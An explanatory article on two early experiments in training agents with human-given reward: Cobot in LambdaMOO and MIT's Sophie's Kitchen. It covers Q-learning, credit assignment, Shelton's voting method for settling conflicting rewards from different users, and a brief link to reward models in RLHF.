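# Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: what two early experiments showed about how people use reward to teach agents

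## What were Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, and what does it mean to train an agent with live reward?

Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen were two early experiments in which people trained a computer program by rewarding and punishing it while it ran. Cobot was a software agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses how to act. Researchers at AT&T Labs placed it in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where 254 users rewarded or punished it over five months in 2000. Sophie's Kitchen was a mid-2000s computer game from the MIT Media Lab in which one player at a time trained a simulated robot to bake a cake.

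Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen both used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reward normally comes from a rule that a programmer writes in advance. In these projects, much or all of it came from people, most of whom had no training in the method, and the researchers recorded how those people used the reward.

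### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The next state depends on that action and often partly on chance. The environment also returns a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Many algorithms build the policy from *Q-values*, the agent's estimates of the total future reward that follows from taking a particular action in a particular state.

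Take a cleaning robot that lives in a hall and a study, with its charger in the study. In the hall it can wander about or go to the study. In the study it can plug itself in or go back. Plugging in earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and everything else earns 0. All the Q-values start at 0. After every action the robot corrects the Q-value of what it has just done, using the update rule of a standard algorithm, Q-learning:

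new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. "Best next Q" is the highest Q-value in the state the robot reaches next. In this example, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.8.

On the first trial the robot happens to go to the study, which earns nothing, so the Q-value of going there stays at 0. Then it plugs in, and the Q-value of plugging in rises to 0.5. On the second trial, going to the study again earns nothing, but it now leads to a state where an action worth 0.5 is available, so its Q-value rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The Q-value of plugging in rises to 0.75. On the third trial the two values reach 0.4 and 0.875. If the robot keeps repeating these actions, the values approach 0.8 and 1.

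The example shows how the method handles *credit assignment*, deciding which past actions a reward is for. The robot gets a reward only for the last step, but over repeated trials some of the credit passes back to the step before it. The example also shows why the robot needs *exploration*, since it would never find the charger if it never tried the study. Agents therefore choose with some randomness, taking actions with higher Q-values more often but sometimes trying the others. Both Cobot and the robot in Sophie's Kitchen chose their actions roughly this way.

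### When a person supplies the reward

The programmer ordinarily decides what earns reward. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that gives the fullest account of Sophie's Kitchen, lists defining the reward signal among the jobs that make machine learning hard for non-experts to use. Even an expert would struggle to define it for some tasks. For example, no one can write a formula for which remarks a group of friends will find amusing, and hand-written rules would become outdated as their tastes changed.

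An obvious way round this is to let people send the reward themselves. The owner of the cleaning robot could have two buttons, one sending +1 and the other −1, and the update rule would use that number in place of the charger's reward or add the two together. Nothing else in the algorithm has to change. By 2006 this had become a popular way to teach robots and game characters, according to Thomaz, who gives the Cobot work as one example.

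This convenience depends on human reward behaving like reward from an environment. Thomaz describes such systems as treating a person's input as indistinguishable from any other feedback and assuming that it concerns only past actions. The second assumption can be false. Suppose the cleaning robot, before it has learned anything, wanders about the hall and stops facing the study door. Its owner presses +1, meaning "yes, go in there". The algorithm applies the reward to the action just finished, wandering, and raises its Q-value from 0 to 0.5, which makes the robot more likely to stay in the hall.

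Environmental reward is also steady. An agent gets the same reward each time it reaches its charger, but an owner who laughs at a trick on Monday may find it tedious by Friday, which changes the quantity that the Q-values estimate.

A charger can give reward every time the robot plugs itself in, but an owner who sees the robot doing this correctly may reasonably stop pressing the button. Plain Q-learning treats no press as a reward of 0, so the value of plugging in, which had reached 0.875, falls to about 0.44 after one unrewarded success. A designer can work around this, for instance by skipping the update when no one presses anything, but only after noticing that a person not pressing the button means something different from the environment returning a reward of 0. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) contrasts its human users with the "automated and indefatigable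 reward source" of typical applications.

The two research groups approached the assumption differently. The Cobot team expected trouble from the start. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, lists the ways an online community strains the standard method: users disagree with one another, are inconsistent, get bored, vary in how well they understand what their rewards do, and supply very little data. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal at MIT, tests by experiment whether the reward people give is compatible with the signal the algorithms expect.

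### LambdaMOO and the Living Room

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. It was one of the longest-running MUDs (multi-user dungeons), online worlds that grew out of text-based role-playing games. Unlike a chat service, a MUD has a world that persists. LambdaMOO's world was a mansion whose connected rooms users described in text and furnished with objects they had programmed. People in the same room shared a chat channel.

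They also acted through *verbs*. When a user typed "comfort buster", everyone in the room read that she comforted Buster. Users had written most verbs, including "comfort", and made them public, so the stock of gestures changed from week to week. The community already had a large vocabulary of approval and disapproval, including hugs and spanks, before anyone thought of using it to train a machine.

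Many LambdaMOO users had known each other for years. The database held about 118,000 objects and some 5,000 active accounts. The objects included earlier artificial characters, such as an automated bartender, a simple chatting agent named Dudley, and a Cockatoo that repeated things it had recently overheard. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes the users as curious, technically savvy and interested in such objects, so LambdaMOO was probably a friendlier place for the experiment than most online communities would have been.

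Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a central public space next to the closet where guests arrived. Five to twenty users were usually present. Over about a year, Cobot recorded 2.9 million events there, an average of one every ten or eleven seconds.

### Cobot before it learned

Before the team introduced Cobot, Charles Isbell, the lead researcher, spent several months in LambdaMOO as an ordinary user named HFh, making friends, learning the etiquette and raising the idea of an agent. Cobot arrived in September 1999, logging in as any user would. At first it answered one or two questions about why it was there and otherwise did nothing.

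Meanwhile, Cobot recorded which verbs each user it met used, which verbs others used on them, and what each pair of users did to each other. After a month the team let users query the results. HFh could ask Cobot how he related to Buster and learn that 62% of their exchanges were plain directed speech, 7% pokes and 3% hugs, and that he was first on Buster's list of "playmates" while Buster was fourteenth on his. Cobot could also tell users which other user behaved most like them. It treated each person's verb counts as a vector and took the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when two people use verbs in identical proportions and 0 when they share none.

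Before Cobot offered statistics, about 3 of every 1,000 events in the Living Room were directed at it. Afterwards the figure quickly rose to over 50, more than double that of the next most popular occupant. Those counts include the queries for statistics, so they measure use more than affection. Isbell's own character also saw a similar jump because he was busy explaining the new feature. Still, the rise coincided with the feature's launch while interaction with the Cockatoo stayed constant, so a general fashion for playing with artificial objects doesn't seem to explain it. Users compared their rankings, teased each other about them and competed to climb Cobot's list of playmates.

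Users also began to hug, kick and spank Cobot, and the team programmed it to respond by picking at random from several plausible replies. In conversation, Cobot at first gave canned answers to common phrases. Later it drew sentences from long documents, choosing them by how many words they shared with what the user had just typed. The team started with the Unabomber's manifesto and went on to film scripts, including *Planet of the Apes*. Many of the replies made no sense, but users seemed to forget those and remember the apt ones.

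Cobot could also imitate, answering a user's gesture the way it had seen others answer that user. Isbell and colleagues found that the responses had to be specific to the person. To "zap" somebody with static electricity was a friendly greeting from some users and a sign of extreme displeasure from others. This bears on reward because the same gesture could be positive or negative depending on who made it.

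Until May 2000, Cobot acted only when someone addressed it, apart from greeting a few of its heaviest users. The team then changed it so that every few minutes it could also act unprompted, for example by proposing a topic or introducing two strangers, and gave users commands to reward or punish it.

Cobot's popularity made this step possible. Cobot could learn from people only if they bothered to teach it, and even though it was well known, the team collected fewer than 700 training examples a month. Users would more likely have silenced an unknown program that began interrupting conversations than trained it, since people on LambdaMOO had little patience for "spam". Some residents did complain that Cobot raised the noise level. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) attributes Cobot's acceptance largely to its original services. The team kept all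 of these running during the learning experiment and thought this was perhaps necessary.

### Sophie's Kitchen and the sequence of events

Andrea Thomaz built Sophie's Kitchen as a doctoral student of the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab. In the game, a simulated robot named Sophie tried things out in a small kitchen, and the player's job was to teach it to bake a cake by using the mouse to send it positive and negative reward. Thomaz designed the game to study the teachers. She used standard Q-learning because researchers understood it well, and she logged every action and reward. On the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the researchers ask whether traditional reinforcement learning's assumptions about reward hold when the reward comes from a human. Eighteen people played in the first laboratory study, and about 200 took part in follow-up studies of modified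 versions.

The main dates run as follows:

- **September 1999:** Cobot enters LambdaMOO.
- **2000:** The AT&T team publishes its account of Cobot as a reporter of social statistics.
- **10 May 2000:** The learning version of Cobot goes live in the Living Room. The team analyses its logs up to 10 October.
- **2001:** The team publishes its results on learning from users' rewards.
- **2005:** Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, present an early version of Sophie's Kitchen.
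- **2006:** Thomaz submits her thesis in May. In July Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, report at a conference in Boston on how players used reward and on a redesigned robot. The Cobot team's long journal article appears in the same year.
- **2007:** Thomaz and Breazeal publish a follow-up on the difference between positive and negative feedback.
- **2008:** Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, bring the Sophie's Kitchen work together in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

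### One community and one kitchen

In both experiments, a person could send a positive or negative number at almost any moment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the number as reward. The agent kept acting without waiting for this feedback, and the trainer did not need to know how the algorithm worked.

The two experiments differed mostly in who was teaching and what they wanted. Cobot had many trainers at once, who came and went over months in a place they visited for other reasons. No one had set them a task, so they could reward whatever they liked. This makes Cobot good evidence about what people do when left to themselves, but the community can't be rerun under changed conditions. Each player in Sophie's Kitchen was alone with the robot for a single session, with a goal the experimenter had chosen. This setting is more artificial, but Thomaz could change one feature of the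 game and have new people play it.

The fixed goal also makes a player's rewards easier to interpret. Thomaz knew what each player was trying to achieve, so she could judge whether a single reward made sense as praise for what the robot had just done. Isbell's team couldn't do this, because they relied on the rewards to show what each LambdaMOO user wanted from Cobot. A reward that looked odd might have been a mistake, a joke or a sign of unusual taste.

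## How did Cobot turn commands, hugs and spanks into a learning signal?

Before anyone could train Cobot, Isbell and colleagues had to decide what it could do unprompted. LambdaMOO users spent much of their time on conversation, word games and gestures, so the team looked for actions that would fit in with these, make sense to users and be unlikely to irritate them. When the team first announced the plan, it imagined that Cobot might learn when to hug, wave to or comfort someone. The final list instead consisted of eight kinds of remark and the option of saying nothing.

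| Action | What Cobot did |
|---|---|
| Silence | Said nothing until its next turn |
| Sports topic | Announced that it wanted to discuss sports |
| Politics topic | Announced that it wanted to discuss politics |
| Sports sentence | Quoted a sentence from the sports section of the *Boston Globe* |
| Politics sentence | Quoted a sentence from the paper's politics section |
| Noun roll call | Started a roll call with a noun from a recent remark |
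| Verb-phrase roll call | Started a roll call with a verb phrase from a recent remark |
| Social commentary | Described the current state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet" |
| Introduction | Introduced two users whom it had never seen interact |

A roll call was a word game that LambdaMOO users already played. If someone said she was tired of Monica Lewinsky, another user might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in. Cobot could play without understanding the remark, because it only had to take a few words from something a user had recently typed. It saved those words and sometimes reused them.

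Social commentary and introductions drew on Cobot's social statistics. Introductions were not always possible, since Cobot sometimes had no pair of strangers to introduce.

Each action covered many possible remarks, and the newspaper constantly supplied new ones. This kept the list of actions short, which mattered because users provided so few training examples. It also limited what Cobot could learn. If a user punished it for one dull baseball report, it could only become less likely to quote the sports section in general. It could not learn that she disliked baseball and enjoyed tennis.

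### Which action a reward was for

At set intervals averaging a few minutes, Cobot picked one of the nine actions at random, using the probabilities in its policy. It credited that action with any reward or punishment that arrived before the next pick. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, much as the cleaning robot's update rule did.

The logs fit this description. Isbell and colleagues counted 63,123 of these actions in five months (153 days) of logs, or roughly one every 3.5 minutes. This rate is only approximate for the Living Room, because it assumes that Cobot never went offline and because Cobot acted more often in its own home, where it was usually alone. Some of the actions were also to stay silent. If Cobot had chosen evenly among the nine actions, it would have made an unprompted remark about once every four minutes.

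At the Living Room's usual pace, nearly twenty events passed between one of Cobot's own actions and the next. That gave a user time to read a roll call, join in and then reward it. But if she took too long to type her reward, she might send it just after Cobot had quoted the *Boston Globe*, and the rule would credit the quotation instead of the roll call. A longer interval would make this mistake less common but also leave more time for users to reward Cobot for something else.

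### Commands and gestures

The team added two verbs, "reward" and "punish", which any user could type at any time to give Cobot explicit reward. The first sent Cobot a positive number and the second a negative one.

The team also counted several gestures that users already made towards Cobot, such as hug and spank, as implicit reward. A newcomer to the Living Room who had never heard of the "reward" verb could train Cobot with a hug, perhaps without knowing it.

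A hug or spank counted for only a fraction of an explicit reward or punishment, probably because it was weaker evidence of what the user thought of Cobot's behaviour. People hugged Cobot for many reasons besides rewarding it. In the transcripts that Isbell and colleagues published before the learning experiment, one user snuggles with Cobot because it has just come back online and she has missed it. Another, Ratman, responds to Cobot's "Hello" by spanking it. Cobot also tended to hug people back, so a user might hug it just to see what it would do. If gestures had counted in full, one playful spank could have cancelled out a deliberate reward.

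Cobot added up everything a user sent during the same interval. Typing "reward" three times counted for more than typing it once, and a single hug counted for less than either. Users could exploit this. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton expects people who know they are training a system to try all kinds of reward strategies to steer it. Cobot learned separately from each user's rewards, partly so that its most active trainers could not dominate its behaviour.

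### The state features and the policy

A roll call that is funny in the middle of a lively conversation might be annoying when everyone is trying to talk about something else. Cobot therefore needed some description of the situation in which it was acting. It used a set of numbers called *features*, and it kept a separate set for each user:

- **Social summary:** four numbers. Two measured how fast the user was producing events and how fast other people were directing events at the user. The other two gave the share of the people present who were among the user's ten main playmates, and the share who had the user among theirs.
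- **Mood:** how much people had recently used each of eight groups of common verbs. The team grouped verbs whose use tended to rise and fall together, such as "grin" and "smile".
- **Rates:** how fast the users present, and Cobot itself, were producing events.
- **Room:** where Cobot was.
- **Roll call:** three yes-or-no facts. These were whether Cobot had already used its saved words, whether anyone had started a roll call since Cobot last did, and whether there had been one since Cobot last saved new words.
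- **Bias:** a feature that always equalled 1 when the user was present.

These features describe how busy and friendly the room was, but not what people were talking about. Cobot could therefore learn that a user disliked being offered a new topic when the room was busy, but not that she disliked being offered politics during an argument about politics.

The simple Q-learning in the cleaning robot example stores a separate number for every action in every state. Cobot could not do this because rates and percentages can take any value, which made the number of possible states effectively infinite. Instead, it used a *linear policy*. For each user, it stored one weight for every combination of feature and action. To score an action, Cobot multiplied each feature by the matching weight and added up the results. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a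 negative weight made it less likely. All the weights started at 0, so at first Cobot was equally likely to choose any of the nine actions, with a probability of about 0.11 each.

Suppose a user's rewards have raised the bias weight for noun roll calls to 1 and all her other weights are still 0. A common way to turn scores into probabilities makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. With this method, when she is the only user present, the chance of a noun roll call is *e* / (*e* + 8), or about 0.25. Now suppose she gets tired of roll calls when other people have been starting them too. Her punishments might give the feature for a recent roll call a weight of −1 for that action. When the feature is on, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the chance falls back to 0.11.

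The bias weights therefore stored what a user liked in general, and the other weights adjusted this to the circumstances. These adjustments were much harder to learn because they involved many more weights. The social summary, mood, roll call and bias features alone come to sixteen numbers, which makes 144 weights per user across the nine actions. With so few rewards, Cobot could not have set more than a few of most people's weights reliably, although the nine bias weights were enough to record a simple liking for roll calls.

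### A hug for the wrong thing

Cobot still answered questions, chatted and returned hugs far more often than it took one of the nine actions, but the algorithm had no weights for these replies. The credit rule assigned any reward for a reply to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken last.

Suppose that at 9:00 Cobot picks a noun from somebody's complaint about work and announces "DEADLINES ROLL CALL". Nobody joins in. At 9:01 a user asks Cobot how she relates to Buster, and it whispers the figures to her. She is delighted to be at the top of Buster's list of playmates, so she hugs Cobot. Cobot will not take its next unprompted action until about 9:03, so it credits the hug to the roll call. If a hug is worth 0.5, the algorithm records a reward of 0.5 from her for the roll call and raises her weights for noun roll calls. Cobot is now slightly more likely to start one when she is in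 the room, although she ignored the last one and may have found it irritating.

Isbell and colleagues call such rewards "erroneous" and treat them as noise in the training. The error came from the credit rule, not the user. She hugged Cobot because she liked what it did, but the rule assigned credit based only on when she hugged it.

The team could not have removed these errors without creating other problems. Cobot did not mark which remarks it made on its own initiative. Some users could easily tell, but others could not, and a user who simply felt like hugging Cobot had no reason to care. Labelling every remark would have cluttered the room, and switching off the replies would have removed the services that made Cobot welcome. The team could have ignored any hug that arrived shortly after a reply, but some of those hugs would have been for something Cobot had started itself, such as a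 roll call, and Cobot received too few rewards to discard them. A better system might have asked users what they were rewarding, but that would have made hugging Cobot feel less spontaneous.

The damage depended on how many of these rewards a user gave. Many stray hugs spread evenly across all nine actions would mostly cancel out, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if a user hugged Cobot only a few times, one or two stray hugs could make her seem to have a preference.

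Silence was an especially awkward case because users could see a roll call but not Cobot's decision to say nothing. Someone might reward Cobot for keeping quiet, but a hug that arrived during a silence was more likely meant for a reply or an earlier remark. Cobot would still credit the hug to the silence and become a little more likely to stay quiet around that user.

### Learning without annoying the room

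Cobot could get more training examples by speaking more often, but that would have given users more reason to get rid of it. To find a compromise before the launch, the team tested the new software on a separate agent in a private room with a few friendly users. They tuned the learning algorithm's settings and how often the agent spoke unprompted. Isbell and colleagues describe the second adjustment as extremely important, because users disliked spam from programs most of all.

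The public version had a built-in limit on how often it could take one of the nine actions. It whispered its answers to statistical questions so that only the person who asked would see them, unless that person told it to answer aloud.

These precautions were not always enough. LambdaMOO already had a "gag" command, which hid an object's text from the user who typed it, but users wanted a better way to quiet Cobot, so the team added a "silence" verb. Any user who typed it stopped Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, although Cobot could still whisper replies.

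Users could also express disapproval with the "silence" verb, which quieted Cobot at once. Punishing it for a roll call only made it somewhat less likely to start another. Isbell and colleagues do not say whether Cobot also counted silencing as a punishment. If it did not, some of the users who disliked its behaviour most may have taught it nothing.

Some people used Cobot to add to the noise, for instance by asking it the same question aloud again and again. In response, the team let a group of regulars, along with Cobot's owners, make Cobot ignore a particular user. Cobot would then stop interacting with that person, except to mention occasionally that it was ignoring them. The team considered these controls the minimum necessary.

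## How can one agent act on conflicting rewards from many people?

Users could quiet Cobot with the "silence" verb, but that did not resolve the conflict when two people in the same room rewarded Cobot for opposite things. Cobot could take only one action at a time, so it needed a rule for choosing an action based on many people's rewards.

Isbell and colleagues kept a separate policy for each user, and each time Cobot acted, it combined the policies of the users who were present. A simpler method would have been to pool everyone's rewards and learn one policy for the whole community.

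### Why Cobot kept its users apart

The team's first reason was that people's tastes differ, so Cobot had to know who was in the room. A single shared policy could have included a yes-or-no feature for whether each person was present, but the algorithm would have had to learn from the rewards how much these features mattered. The policy could also have applied one person's tastes to another. If HFh rewarded roll calls and Buster was usually there when he did, a shared policy would raise the roll call weights for both, and Cobot would start roll calls when Buster was alone, although Buster had never asked for one.

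The team was also short of data. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and Isbell and colleagues expected people to stop training it if they didn't see an effect quickly. If a shared description of the room had recorded which of roughly 250 users were present, there would have been about 10⁷⁵ possible combinations of people. That number matters most for an agent that stores a value for every state. Cobot's linear policy would have needed only nine extra weights per user, as many as the bias weights it already stored.

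Separate policies also had a drawback, because Cobot learned nothing about one user from another. The 700 examples a month, spread over the 254 people who trained it, came to fewer than three per person. Cobot started from nothing with every newcomer, even if everyone else in the room was already tired of the same joke.

The team's last reason was that they expected a few people to do most of the training. They were right. One user, whom they call User M, accounted for nearly a fifth of the actions that received any reward or punishment. With a shared policy, User M's taste would have shaped Cobot's behaviour even when User M was away. Separate policies let the team limit how much any one person affected Cobot's choices.

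### Why adding up the rewards fails

Suppose one user sends +1 whenever Cobot starts a roll call and another sends +2 whenever it stays quiet. If Cobot tries to maximize the sum of their rewards, it will learn to stay quiet. The first user can reverse this by sending +3 for roll calls, and the second can then send +4. Cobot will learn the behavior preferred by whoever sends the larger numbers, whether or not that person cares more.

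Cobot's users could raise their totals by repeating a command. In the logs that Isbell and colleagues analysed, the rewards and punishments from User M add up to about 608 over 594 actions, or 1.02 per action. Those from User S, another keen trainer, add up to about 106 over 69 actions, or 1.54 per action. We can't tell from these totals whether User S felt more strongly about each action or just typed the command more often.

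Shelton, a member of the Cobot team, calls rewards from different people incomparable. His example is a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room, and each resident rewards it by turning a dial. A resident who turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control. Rescaling everyone's numbers would not fully solve this, because people can also space their rewards differently. One might send 1, 2 and 3 for good, better and best, and another 1, 4 and 9.

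The system can compare rewards from the same person. If a resident gives more reward under one policy than under another, the system can infer that she prefers the first. Shelton's algorithm uses rewards only for this purpose and settles conflicts between people by a kind of vote.

### Equal votes and preferred policies

The algorithm gives every source that is present the same total amount of *effort*, which it can spread over the states as it likes. In each state, the source also has a *vote*, a set of probabilities for the actions. The agent's policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

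π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of taking action a in state x, αₛ(x) is the effort source s puts into that state, and vₛ(x, a) is its vote for the action. Both sums run over the sources present. Each source's efforts add up to 1 over all the states, and its votes add up to 1 in each state. If one source puts 0.6 of its effort into a state and another puts in 0.2, the first has three times the weight there but less effort left for other states.

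To decide how each source should vote, the algorithm estimates what the source would gain from any given policy. It assumes that a source has a preferred policy p and that its return, the average reward it gives over the long run, falls as the agent's policy moves away from p. It measures the distance in each state by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / π(a))

The sum runs over the actions. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are the same, and it is large when the agent rarely takes an action the source favours. For example, if a source gives two actions equal probability and the agent takes them 75% and 25% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14.

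The full estimate for source s is:

estimated return = bₛ − cₛ × Σ βₛ(x) × Dₛ(x)

The weights βₛ(x) sum to 1 over all states and represent how much each state matters to the source. The constants bₛ and cₛ account for the size of the numbers the source uses.

The agent doesn't know p or β at first. It tries different policies and records the average reward that each source gives under each one. The formula makes the return a weighted sum of the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, so the agent can find the weights by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Suppose that in a problem with a single state the fitted weights are 3 for action A and 1 for action B. The preferred policy is then 75% A and 25% B. If the person giving these rewards doubles them all, the weights become 6 and 2, and the preferred policy doesn't change.

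This makes the algorithm insensitive to the scale of a person's rewards and to any constant added to them. It doesn't fully remove other distortions. For example, the algorithm may still estimate different preferences for two people with the same taste if one's rewards rise as 1, 2, 3 and the other's as 1, 4, 9.

### One state, two sources

Shelton illustrates the voting with a single state and two actions, A and B. Source 1 wants only A, and source 2 wants an even mix of the two. Averaging their preferred policies would mean choosing A 75% of the time.

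But source 2 can do better by exaggerating. If it votes for B alone, the average becomes 50%, which is the mix it wants. Source 1 can't respond, because its vote already goes entirely to A. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither source can gain by changing only its own vote.

The algorithm finds such points by repeated *best responses*. Each source's first vote is its preferred policy. The algorithm then works out the vote that would suit each source best if the others didn't change, replaces all the votes at once and repeats until they settle. If the changes grow from one round to the next, it moves the votes only halfway to the new ones.

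Suppose two sources vote on two actions, A and B. Source 1 wants the agent to choose A with probability p₁ and gives A a vote of v₁, while source 2 wants probability p₂ and votes v₂. Since there is only one state, both sources put all their effort into it, and the agent chooses A with probability (v₁ + v₂)/2. Source 1 gets exactly the probability it wants if v₁ = 2p₁ − v₂. If that value is above 1, its best vote is 1, and if it is below 0, its best vote is 0. The same holds for source 2.

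If the two wishes are on opposite sides of one half, say 0.9 and 0.2, source 1 keeps raising its vote and source 2 keeps lowering its vote until they reach 1 and 0, and the agent chooses A half the time. If the wishes are 0.9 and 0.7, source 1 again votes 1, but source 2 votes 0.4, which brings the policy down to the 0.7 it wants. By the same reasoning, wishes of 0.3 and 0.1 give a policy of 0.3. The policy is always the median of the two wishes and one half.

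In Shelton's example the median of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, so source 2 gets what it wants and source 1 does no better than if source 2 had wanted only B. Shelton notes that whether this is the right outcome depends on how one defines the problem. A person who wanted A very strongly would have good reason to object, but the algorithm by design discards the size of her rewards, which is the only evidence of how strongly she wanted it.

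People came and went in the Living Room. Shelton's algorithm can handle this because it stores the sources' preferred policies and works out new votes whenever the group changes. If source 1 leaves, the policy returns to 50% A, the even mix source 2 wants, without further learning. If the agent had stored only the votes, it would be left with source 2's vote for B and would choose B every time.

### Two simulations

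Shelton tested the algorithm on two small simulated problems. The reward sources were fixed rules, so the tests show how the algorithm handles conflicting rewards but not how it would perform with real people.

In Shelton's first experiment, an agent collects cargo in one place and delivers it to three others, each with its own reward source that gives 1 for a delivery there. From a central state the agent can go to any of the four places, but it can't observe whether it is carrying anything. The best policy for one source alone is to choose at random between loading and delivering to that source's place. With all three sources, the algorithm learned to choose each of the four places about equally often. When Shelton removed one source, the policy adjusted to the other two without more training.

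A plain average of the three preferred policies would have earned every source more than the equilibrium did. The agent has cargo only if its last choice was to load, so the chance of a delivery to a given place is the probability of loading times the probability of going there. At the equilibrium all four choices are equally likely, so this is 1/4 × 1/4, or one delivery in 16 choices. The plain average loads half the time and goes to each delivery place one time in six, which gives each source one delivery in 12 choices. The equilibrium does worse because a vote for loading helps all three sources and a vote for a delivery helps only one, so each source's best response puts too little weight on loading.

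The second problem favours the equilibrium. The agent moves left or right along a row of nine states, starting from state 5 in the middle. Source 1 rewards it for entering state 1 at the left end, and source 2 for entering state 9 at the right end. After entering either end, the agent cannot turn back and has to go round a loop to state 5. One move in ten goes in the wrong direction.

Source 1's preferred policy is to go left everywhere in the row, and source 2's is to go right. Averaging the two policies would make the agent choose left and right equally often in every state between the doors, and this random walk would take 16 moves on average to get from the middle to one of the ends. If the rewards were added instead, the agent could get the highest total by going round one loop forever, and the other source would get nothing.

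Both sources rate state 5 as important but disagree about it, so Shelton's algorithm put most of each source's effort there. States 3 and 4 matter much more to source 1 than to source 2, so source 1 needs little effort to win in them. The resulting agent picks a direction at random in state 5 and keeps going, reaching a door in about five moves. Both sources get regular rewards. If one of them leaves, the agent switches to the best loop for the other.

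Shelton makes the comparison with averaging only for this second problem. The two problems suggest that the equilibrium helps when sources care about different states and the agent has to follow through on a choice, but that it can waste reward when the sources need the same thing. Shelton also notes that the KL estimate assumes each source has a single best policy, so it fits badly when two quite different policies would please a source equally.

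### Can a source gain by lying?

Shelton argues that no source could do better by "lying" about what it rewards, because the algorithm already gives each source its best possible vote. This would be useful in a place like LambdaMOO, given the reward strategies he expects people to try.

With one state, two sources and two actions, a source can't move the median closer to its true preference by misstating that preference. Suppose one source wants action A 90% of the time and the other wants it 20% of the time, and the agent chooses A 50% of the time. If the first source claims to want A always, the result is still 50%. If it claims to want A less than half the time, the result falls below 50%, further from what it wants.

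With several states, a source can gain by lying. Suppose the agent can do A or B in each of two states, X and Y. Source 1 cares only about X and wants A there. Source 2 cares equally about both states and wants B in both. If both are honest, source 1 puts all its effort into X. Nobody opposes source 2 in Y, so it needs only a little effort to get B there and can put almost all its effort into X. The agent then chooses A in X about half the time.

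Now suppose source 1 gives rewards as if it also wanted A in Y, with 90% of its concern on X and 10% on Y. At the new equilibrium, the algorithm puts about 0.85 of source 1's effort into X and 0.15 into Y. Source 2 can no longer hold Y with very little effort, so it puts about 0.35 there and has 0.65 left for X. The agent now chooses A in X with probability 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%. Source 1 has gained in X and lost nothing, since it doesn't actually care what happens in Y.

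In equilibrium, no source can do better by changing only its own vote. But a source may still gain by giving false rewards, because they change the agent's estimate of what that source wants before the voting begins, and the other sources' votes then change in response. A LambdaMOO user would probably not have worked this out in advance, but people can discover that a false reward helps them by trying it.

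### Which rule did Cobot use?

Isbell and colleagues write that Cobot chose its actions from a "mixture of the policies of the users present" and refer readers to Shelton for the details. This mixture appears to be a plain average, a method that Shelton shows fails in the one-way door problem.

The Cobot papers and Shelton's published work also describe different learning methods. The Cobot papers describe a *policy gradient* algorithm, which adjusts the policy's weights directly in the direction that should raise the reward. Shelton's published algorithm fits an estimate of each source's return by least squares and spreads effort over a list of separate states. Cobot's features ruled out such a list, so the team would have had to change the published algorithm to use it.

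Shelton's MIT doctoral thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2001), develops another way to estimate returns from little data. *Importance sampling* reuses old experience to judge a new policy. If the agent took an action 25% of the time and a new policy would take it 50% of the time, the rewards that followed it count double. The agent can estimate the return of every possible policy this way, and use the estimates to balance several goals as their importance changes. The abstract describes applying the method to an automated market-maker, a program that buys and sells in an electronic market, and doesn't mention Cobot. The exact rule Cobot used remains unclear.

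Cobot's actions shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever User M, who loved them, was in the room. Suppose User M was there with nine people for whom Cobot had learned no clear preference, so that their policies gave all nine of its actions equal probability. Two of those actions were roll calls, so these policies would have chosen roll calls 22% of the time. User M's policy chose them 99% of the time, so a plain average of the ten policies would have raised the probability to about 30%. In Shelton's equilibrium, the nine others would have counted as wanting an even mix, and their votes would have cancelled User M's completely. The observed shift therefore fits a plain average better, unless the team gave no vote to people who had barely trained Cobot.

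A plain average probably did Cobot little harm. The one-way door agent fails because it has to make many moves in the same direction before anyone rewards it. Cobot, by contrast, could start a roll call for one person and introduce two strangers for another a few minutes later, and neither action would interfere with the other.

### Disagreement in current training methods

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and choose the better one, and developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons avoid some of the trouble with Cobot's rewards because they record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

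But if the developers pool all the comparisons, they reduce the raters' disagreement to a single score for each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A common form of reward model would score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and a language model trained only to maximise the score would always give A. If each rater had an equal vote, as in Shelton's scheme, the model would give A 60% of the time. Pooling also gives more weight to raters who make more comparisons, which is the problem the Cobot team foresaw with its heavy trainers.

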